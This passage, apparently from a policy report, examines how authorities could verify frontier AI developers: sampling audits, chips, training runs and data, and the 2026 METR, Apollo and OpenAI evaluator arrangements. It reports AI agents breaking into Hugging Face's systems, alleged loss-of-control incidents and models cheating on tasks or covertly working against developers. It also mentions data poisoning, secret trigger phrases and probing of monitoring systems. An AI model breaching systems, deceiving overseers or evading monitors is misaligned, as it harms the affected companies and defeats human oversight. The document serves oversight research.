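With only ten developers, the authority should re-check part of every audit, for the same reason that it should visit every developer and sample its models. Suppose each audit contains 50 tests and one auditor has falsified five. Repeating two of the ten audits in full takes 100 tests and gives a 20 per cent chance of choosing the falsified audit, while repeating 10 random tests from every audit takes the same number and gives a 69 per cent chance of including at least one falsified test. The auditor must not know in advance which tests the authority will repeat.

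Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Every re-check gives another group of people access to unreleased models or security plans, and an assigned auditor may also work for the developer's rivals. The authority could reduce the risk by keeping the re-checking team small and having it work on the developer's own computers. The developer would also have to keep an exact copy of each model the auditor tested. A chimney's emissions may be much the same ten days later, but a developer can change a model within days, and without the copy, a different result could be due to that change rather than a faulty audit.

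Re-checks are also less informative where the auditor's conclusion is a judgement. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same place and compare the two readings. An AI authority can re-check a test score or a record of who had access to a model in the same way, so the Illinois compliance audits are at least partly suitable for re-checks. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have to decide whether safeguards are adequate, and two honest experts could disagree about that. The authority could ask a second team to reach its own view without seeing the first report, but it could not fairly base an examiner's pay on the difference between the two views.

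## Sampling chips, training runs and training data

By repeating an auditor's tests, an authority can check whether the auditor was right about the models it examined, but not whether the developer trained another model or used data it had promised to leave out. To check that, inspectors have to examine the training itself, which is too extensive to examine in full. A large run can use tens of thousands of chips for weeks and process billions of pieces of text.

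Inspectors therefore need a sample. If they draw *s* items from a list of *N*, never the same one twice, and *k* of the *N* are violations, the chance that they draw at least one violation is

1 − (*N* − *k* choose *s*) ÷ (*N* choose *s*)

where "*N* choose *s*" is the number of different ways to pick *s* items from *N*. Take a developer that carried out 20 training runs in a year, of which inspectors examine 5. If one run broke the rules, they have a 25 per cent chance of drawing it. If three did, 6,188 of the 15,504 possible samples contain none of the three, so the chance of drawing at least one is 60 per cent.

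### Shavit's proposal to sample chips

A developer that writes the list of runs itself can leave a forbidden one off. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed sampling the chips instead. Thousands of expensive chips are harder to hide than an entry on a list, and every chip that takes part in training holds some of the model's weights (its parameters) in memory. The scheme works as follows:

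1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that in practice only those weights could produce, and stores it where the owner can't alter it.
2. The owner keeps a *training transcript* of every run, with the settings, the data in the order of use, and checkpoints saved along the way. It gives the authority hashes of the transcript, so it can't rewrite the transcript later without the authority noticing.
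3. Inspectors draw chips at random from a register of everything the owner holds. They go to the chips or have them sent to a neutral site, where they check the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the owner must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides check it by repeating parts of the training on a computer cluster that both trust.
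5. If the transcript is genuine, the authority uses it to check whether the run broke a rule, for example by using too much computation or forbidden data.

The snapshots have to come at random times, because an owner who knew the schedule could load innocuous weights just before each one. The trusted cluster has no outside connection and reports only whether the checks succeeded, so the inspectors never see the weights or the data.

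### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip with a snapshot from the forbidden run. Shavit calculates how many they must examine in each monitoring period:

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − (*H* ÷ *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)))] × (*T*ₘ ÷ *T*)

The table defines the symbols and applies the formula to two training runs. The first is as large as the run that produced PaLM, a 2022 Google language model. The second is a hypothetical run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, by an owner with a million chips. Both calculations use Shavit's values for the speed of an Nvidia H100 chip and the frequency of snapshots.

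| Symbol | Meaning | PaLM-sized run | Run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* | Operations above which a run counts as large | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| *a* | Operations one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| *T* | Length of the run in days | 30 | 30 |
| *C* | Chips the owner has | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| *f* | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *T*ₘ | Length of the monitoring period in days | 30 | 30 |
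| *p* | Desired chance of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *s* | Chips to inspect per monitoring period | 245 | 62 |
| | Chips to inspect per year | About 2,980 | About 750 |

The PaLM-sized run needs at least *H* ÷ *aT* = 988 chips, or about 1 per cent of the owner's 100,000. A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in 30 days. Each chip that inspectors draw therefore has a 0.94 per cent chance of holding evidence, and the chance that 245 draws all miss it is just under 10 per cent. The yearly total matches the figure in Shavit's table.

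Detecting the run of 10²⁶ operations takes far fewer inspections, even though the owner has ten times as many chips. The run uses about 38,600 of them, or 3.9 per cent, so random sampling is likely to find one sooner. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so inspecting this company would take less than one full-time inspector. He estimates that a worldwide system to detect a run of 10²⁵ operations among ten million faster chips would need 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

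A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer. If it spread the PaLM-sized run over a year, it would need only 81 chips, but inspectors would get about twelve chances to find them instead of one. The authority would still need about 2,980 inspections a year.

Shavit's 90 per cent chance of detection applies only to runs that reach 2*H*, twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches *H* looks the same as one from a permitted run that stopped at *H*. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10²⁶ operations, an authority would have to set *H* at half that, which would double the monthly inspections to 125.

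The calculation also assumes that one owner supplies all the chips. If ten companies with a million chips each shared the run of 10²⁶ operations equally, each would contribute about 3,860 chips. An authority that inspected 62 chips at one of the companies would have a 20 per cent chance of finding evidence. It would have to inspect 62 chips at each of the ten companies to raise the chance to 90 per cent.

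Another assumption is that every chip keeps accurate logs. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections, but he expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could see. Exemptions may be a bigger problem. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to distinguish these jobs from AI training, so he concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until someone found one. If the owner of a million chips could exempt a tenth of them, the whole run would need only some of the exempt chips.

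### Chips that are not on the register

Shavit proposes starting the register of chip owners at the factories. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. A group of governments could monitor their production lines, track each chip to its buyer and record every resale.

Random inspections can reveal some errors in this register. If a company has secretly sold 1 per cent of its registered chips, inspectors who ask to see 62 at random have a 46 per cent chance of picking at least one that was sold. If they ask for 245, the chance is 91 per cent. Sampling from the register can't reveal chips that the company has but the register omits.

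Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by 2023. Many lack the security features that the scheme requires, and governments may be unable to locate some of them. About 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, according to the think tank estimate cited earlier. Shavit calculates that 38,600 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. The smuggled chips probably went to many buyers, and some were slower than H100s, but a register that omits that many chips could still miss a run large enough for the law to regulate.

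To find unregistered chips, an authority would need evidence from outside the register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes using electricity records and infrared images of a data centre's heat. These can reveal a large site but can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Ansari also describes how to check registered chips without a visit. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

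No known method would reliably find small clusters. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how governments could enforce a ban on research that improves AI. He cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Even if eight such chips were on a register of a million and logged honestly, inspectors would have to examine about 263,000 chips a month for a 90 per cent chance of finding one of the eight that held a snapshot. Shavit's scheme therefore suits rules on very large training runs but is of little use against small experiments. For secret projects, Scher puts whistleblowers and intelligence work first.

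### What has changed since 2023

Later proposals keep much of Shavit's scheme, but nobody has put it into operation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes re-running random segments of training and checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) keeps both the re-running and the weight snapshots. It rates the snapshots' feasibility as medium, gives a timescale of one to five years, and treats them as extra security on top of records kept by the data centre.

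Some parts of the scheme are closer to ready than others. Ansari rates 20 hardware measures and finds that inspectors could visit data centres now, while a chip register needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Proof of what a chip was training is further off. In April 2026, Ansari rated it, along with meters built into chips to count their operations, as plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A programme that began today would therefore take roughly five to eight years.

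For now, inspectors could draw serial numbers at random and confirm that a company still has those chips, but the chips would hold no trustworthy record of the computations run on them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that more research is needed on preventing tampering by a well-resourced state and on protecting the owner's secrets. Developers also use different chips and connect them in different ways, so a single logging method may not work for every setup.

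Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Spreading training out in this way makes visits to individual data centres less informative. It affects chip sampling less, because sampling works wherever the chips are, provided that the register includes them and the authority samples chips from all their owners.

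### Re-running parts of a training record

A snapshot is useful only if inspectors can tell whether the transcript that comes with it is genuine. They could repeat the whole run, but that would take as much computation as the original. *Proof of learning*, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes much less. Inspectors load a saved checkpoint, repeat the next few steps (each an adjustment of the model's weights) using the data listed in the transcript, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

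Inspectors have to repeat the right steps. If a developer falsifies step 40 and then trains honestly from the altered weights, every later step will match its record. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the odds for a run of 200 steps from which an inspector draws 10 at random:

| False steps among 200 | Chance that the 10 drawn include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 41% |

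Detection is somewhat more likely in practice, because an inspector must repeat all the steps since the last checkpoint before checking a given step. If the developer saves a checkpoint every five steps, the chance that the inspection covers at least one of five false steps rises from 23 to 55 per cent.

Sampling is much better at detecting widespread falsification than isolated falsification. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides a record into 1,000 blocks and calculates that checking 1 per cent of them would have about a 65 per cent chance of detecting tampering if a tenth of the blocks were false, but only a 1 per cent chance if one block were false. A developer that wanted to hide a substantial amount of forbidden training would have to falsify many steps, which would make detection more likely.

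Repeating a step exactly is difficult because small variations in how the chips carry out a calculation can change the result slightly each time. Inspectors can accept near matches, but a developer can then try to hide false steps within the tolerance. Researchers have fooled early versions of proof of learning with forged records. Xia and colleagues instead made the training exactly repeatable. In one series of tests on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 steps they repeated matched to the last bit.

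They also tested a complete audit on *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model. The run trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps. They planted three faults: two false readings in the record and one skipped update. The trainer had to seal the record before the auditor drew the sample, so it couldn't alter the entries for the chosen steps afterwards. The auditor drew ten steps, eight of them from the 15 with the most unusual readings, and found one of the false readings. In separate checks aimed at the other two faults, the auditor's program rejected both. If the auditor had drawn all ten steps at random from the whole run, it would have had a 27 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the three faults.

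Choosing steps with unusual readings is a form of risk-based targeting, and it fails in the same way when the warning signs are poor. When Xia and colleagues quadrupled the learning rate (the size of the adjustments) at five steps, an auditor who targeted unusual readings needed 12 samples for a 90 per cent chance of drawing one of the five, compared with 37 under uniform sampling. Targeting also cut the audit time by 49 per cent. But skipped updates did not stand out in the readings, so targeting needed 46 samples and took 38 per cent longer than uniform sampling. The researchers could calculate these sample sizes only because they knew where the faults were, which an inspector wouldn't. A dishonest trainer could also report smoother readings.

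Making training exactly repeatable slows it down. In tests by Xia and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model took 13 to 50 per cent longer to train, depending on the length of the texts. Re-running 1 per cent of a training run of 10²⁶ operations as a check would occupy about 390 H100s for a month at full efficiency. If repeatability also made the full run 13 per cent longer on the same chips, the slowdown would use 13 times as much chip time as the check. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training optimised for speed, and proposes checking instead that gradients, the values used to adjust the model's weights, match within a measured tolerance. It also finds that *zero-knowledge proofs*, which can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

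Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, report a smaller overhead for a system that fingerprints the weights after every update and repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates. Training took up to 19 per cent longer and used up to 11 per cent more memory. A single false update has a 1 per cent chance of being repeated, but the chance of catching at least one of 300 is 95 per cent. The fingerprints make it harder to change the weights secretly between updates. In tests, the system caught nearly every substitution of training data large enough to poison a model (plant harmful behaviour in it).

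Liu and Sharma tested models of only 100 million to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than those of frontier developers. Their fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's computers. They assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate this program, but a frontier developer determined to cheat might have the skill to do so. The prototype by Xia and colleagues needs the same type of chip and the same software for the audit as for the training, so an authority would have to maintain a matching cluster for each system developers use.

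Even a perfect match shows only that the record is consistent with itself. A developer could submit the genuine record of a permitted run and leave out a forbidden one. Shavit's snapshots were meant to prevent this by tying each record to particular chips. Until chips can produce them, an authority has to find unreported runs by other means, such as access to the developer's training logs.

### China's rule for sampling training data

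If a developer truthfully records that it trained on harmful material, re-running the training steps will confirm the record. An authority that wants to restrict what goes into a model therefore has to check the data as well. China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a numerical rule for doing this in February 2024, in TC260-003, a technical document for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Each company assesses its own data or hires someone to do it, and includes the results in its filing with the regulator.

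Under TC260-003, human reviewers must read at least 4,000 items drawn at random from all the training data. At least 96 per cent of those items must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from incitement to subvert the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and appears to keep both figures.

Reviewers can measure a common fault well with a sample of 4,000 items. The data pass if no more than 160 of the sampled items are bad. If 5 per cent of the collection is bad, reviewers can expect to find about 200 bad items, and the data will pass only about 0.2 per cent of the time. If 3 per cent is bad, the data will almost always pass. The size of the collection hardly matters, so a sample of 4,000 is as informative about ten billion documents as about ten million.

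The same sample says almost nothing about rare items. If one item in 100,000 is dangerous, for example because it contains instructions for making a weapon, the chance that the sample includes any such item is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 0.039

or about 4 per cent. In a collection of a billion items, reviewers would therefore probably see none of the 10,000 dangerous ones. If they did find one, the pass rate would still be 99.98 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, they would have to read about 300,000 items. At a minute each, that is 5,000 hours of work, compared with 67 hours for 4,000 items.

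Souly and colleagues (2025), cited by Liu and Sharma, found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. In their experiments, 250 documents were enough. A sample of 4,000 documents from a billion has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing any of those 250.

TC260-003 adds an automated check, in which software must examine at least 10 per cent of the data and find at least 98 per cent of that sample acceptable. In the example with 10,000 dangerous items, this larger sample would contain about 1,000 of them. Software could find many of these if they contain recognisable words, but it might miss poisoned documents that look harmless. The dangerous items would again be too rare to affect whether the data passes, so the company would have to search for them specifically and remove each one.

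Under the rule, a company could also secretly draw several random samples and report only one that passed. If 4.5 per cent of the data is bad, each sample has about a 7 per cent chance of passing, so a company that drew ten would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one that passed.

The sealing method that Xia and colleagues use for training records would prevent this. The company would give the regulator a hash of its complete, numbered data, and the regulator would then pick the 4,000 items using a newly published random number. The company could still leave its worst data off the list, but if it had trained on that data, inspectors who re-ran those training steps with the listed data would get different weights.

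## What inspectors can see of the training process

Inspectors need a developer's data, checkpoints and code to re-run training steps, and outsiders have rarely had all three. Access is a form of coverage inside the firm, because it limits what inspectors can examine there. If the only trace of a violation is in a training log, an authority that visits every developer but can only query finished models will not find it.

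### Levels of access

The table lists seven kinds of access, roughly from shallow to deep. For each, it gives one developer claim that inspectors could test and one they could not. Deeper access doesn't always include the shallower kinds, since a reviewer can interview staff without receiving a model's weights.

| Access | Claim that inspectors can test | Claim that they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a finished model | The model refuses ordinary requests for help with weapons | No secret phrase makes the model misbehave |
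| Model weights | The model is no help with weapons even after someone removes its safeguards | The developer kept weapons research out of the training data |
| Checkpoints | The model did not become more deceptive in its last stage of training | The developer trained no other version |
| Training data and logs | Training never penalised the model for writing down bad intentions | These are the logs of every run |
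| Source code | The monitoring software is designed to check every action by internal AI agents | Nobody bypassed the software last month |
| Staff interviews | Managers discussed a failed safety test before releasing the model | AI has doubled the speed of the company's research |
| Employee-level access | The company published every serious incident in its records | Staff recorded every serious incident |

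Query access is usually the easiest kind to arrange. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could question the final model, see its raw chain of thought, and use a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. But queries can miss rare behaviour, just as a small sample of training data can miss rare documents. If only a secret phrase triggers the behaviour, the tester has to guess that phrase to observe it.

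Inspectors who have the weights can train the model further to see whether a suppressed ability returns, or study its internal activity. They learn what the model is like but little about how it got that way. Checkpoints can show when a behaviour changed. If a model cheats on 2 per cent of test tasks at the start of a training stage and 15 per cent at the end, inspectors know which stage to investigate, but they need the data and logs to learn which tasks rewarded cheating. With the logs, METR could also have checked for itself whether Anthropic's training had penalised bad thoughts in the chain of thought, a question on which the company had to correct its first answer in 2025.

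Inspectors can work out from source code what a monitoring system should catch, and they can attack the system to see what it misses. METR published the results of two such tests in 2026, each lasting three weeks. One METR employee tested part of Anthropic's monitoring, and another tested OpenAI's with an employee of the non-profit Redwood Research. Both tests found new vulnerabilities.

Interviews can point inspectors to problems they did not know to look for, but staff are a poor source of measurements. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

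An evaluator with employee-level access can follow a lead from a conversation to a log to the code without asking for each item. METR wrote in October 2026 that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

### What METR found in Anthropic's internal data

METR's work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research gives some idea of the value of deeper inspection. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the relevant section of the company's February risk report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. The review assessed Anthropic's argument but did not establish how fast the research was going.

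Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR staff interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR used this access to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

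Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure on Anthropic's own benchmark index was 1.9, which METR said was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Inspectors limited to released models might well have missed the acceleration.

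The internal data also changed what METR could say about the company's next risk report, from August. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR said the public version of the August report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

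### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much it relies on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. The proposal describes this as the highest level practiced in January 2026 and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, auditors make even fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, they verify continuously and can rule out material deception by the company.

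Brundage and colleagues consider both AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally out of reach for now. The technical difficulty is clearest at AAL-4, where auditors must rule out deception. To do that, they must know that no record is forged or missing, but the company keeps nearly all the records. Trustworthy logs from the chips would help, but they don't exist yet. AAL-4 would also require enough qualified auditors to keep some at every large developer permanently, and the proposal calls for rapid growth in their numbers.

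Deep access doesn't guarantee high assurance. An evaluator with a company laptop can read thousands of internal documents and still have no way to show that the company left nothing out.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

The two arrangements of autumn 2026 followed a serious incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

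Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access to its internal systems. The team has six members, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

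METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Without customer data, it can't check for itself how customers misuse the models. Excluding privileged material is standard, but a company can have its lawyers direct the investigation of an embarrassing incident, and parts of that investigation may then be privileged. Excluding architecture could matter more as models change, because a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning outside its chain of thought, where nobody could read it. METR would have to infer that change from the model's behaviour.

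Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

METR has the highest of three tiers of access:

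| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

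SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic says its other partnerships, including the one with Accenture, are at an early stage.

### OpenAI's arrangement with four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length from the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research. METR is to examine reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

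| Assessor | What it examines | Materials | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, researchers | Four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records | Not stated |
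| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not stated |

A team of six at Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first claim requires evidence from training, so a tester who can only query the models could hardly assess it.

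Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could search the logs for the gap and publish what it finds. If the logs were unavailable, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer said.

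The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken and a casual remark could end up in a public report as fact. But it also gives OpenAI the most control when a witness contradicts the company and no document settles the matter, which is when an evaluator most needs independence.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to request statements about things they learn informally.

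### Who sets the questions and what readers may learn

At Anthropic, METR can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, which seems to leave it free to choose its questions. At OpenAI, each engagement starts from a scope agreed with the company. METR sets its own priorities there, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

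Examining the largest run makes sense because it may produce the most capable model. But OpenAI knows in advance that METR will examine only that run. California's attorney general, who sued the company that month, alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR could learn little from one run about incidents that began elsewhere.

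The companies also differ in what they withhold. Anthropic excludes three named categories of information. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on three broad grounds: technical infeasibility, security risks and the protection of intellectual property. The last could cover much of what an evaluator wants to know about training. Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture protects some of the same secrets but is easier to define.

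Evaluators at both companies may tell readers about at least some of the limits on their work. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than those for METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. Transluce has less freedom, because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Disclosing a limit doesn't supply the missing information, but it helps regulators see what to request. The EU's AI Office, for example, could ask for the information under its own powers.

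### Trade secrets and redactions

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One of its sources said Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. Another said agreement was hard because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

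The fear of leaks has some basis. METR is working with both companies, so each must trust it not to pass one company's secrets to the other. METR also disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

METR's report on the speed of research at Anthropic shows how much evidence redaction can keep from the public. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR could disclose this, and it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

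Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, as published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what drove the speed-up could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was warning about.

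In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September for publishing as much evidence as possible. She works at METR but wrote in her own name. She thinks the science of losing control of AI is too young for evaluators simply to certify that a company is safe, and that companies' claims are mostly too vague to verify. Outside scientists, she argues, should be able to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions. They could then also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She adds that competitors learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents.

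McCandlish's argument is strongest for techniques that a rival could copy. It is weaker for evidence of whether safeguards work. The usual objection to publishing that evidence is that it would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. This would let regulators check the reasoning without informing competitors, but the independent scientists Cotra has in mind would still see only the redacted version.

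### Too much material for six people

Employee-level access also gives inspectors more material than a small team can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes the METR arrangement but objects that six people will see only "one slice of one company's output". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to resident bank examiners, but the examiner teams at the largest banks are far bigger.

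Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees who each write 30 internal messages a day. Six evaluators who did nothing but read 500 messages a day each would cover about 3 per cent of them. They can cover a particular question much better by searching, but they will find only what somebody thought to look for.

Evaluators can hand some of the reading to AI, with mixed results so far. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More time and more people would have helped.

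### OpenAI's September pledge and the dismissals

Critics of OpenAI's programme compare it with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages. Thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company could set different terms for each assessor.

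OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, one of its managers, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This access goes well beyond querying a finished model, but it is still less than employees have, since they can read internal messages and speak to colleagues without prior approval. If OpenAI treats the programme as a first step, it could still fulfil the pledge later.

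When the dispute over staff contact arose, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. All three have since criticised the November terms, which they say make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that no colleague could explain why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

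Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified, and a company has to be able to discipline employees who leak. But even a justified dismissal could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators if they don't know exactly what they may say. Evaluators would then learn less from interviews, even with employees OpenAI had approved. A written list of permitted subjects, with protection for anyone who keeps to it, would reduce this effect. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

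### What the evaluators had published by early December

As of early December 2026, neither arrangement appears to have produced a published assessment. METR's November report on Anthropic came from an earlier project, which McCandlish described as separate from the embedded evaluators. On 20 October, only five days after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published a review of another section of the company's August risk report. SecureBio had published a pilot review of an earlier risk report.

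METR has said that its report from inside Anthropic will describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. At OpenAI, Apollo plans two reports, one on what training encouraged and one on testing, internal use and detection. If the assessors started on the day of the announcement, Transluce's first six weeks will end in late December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027.
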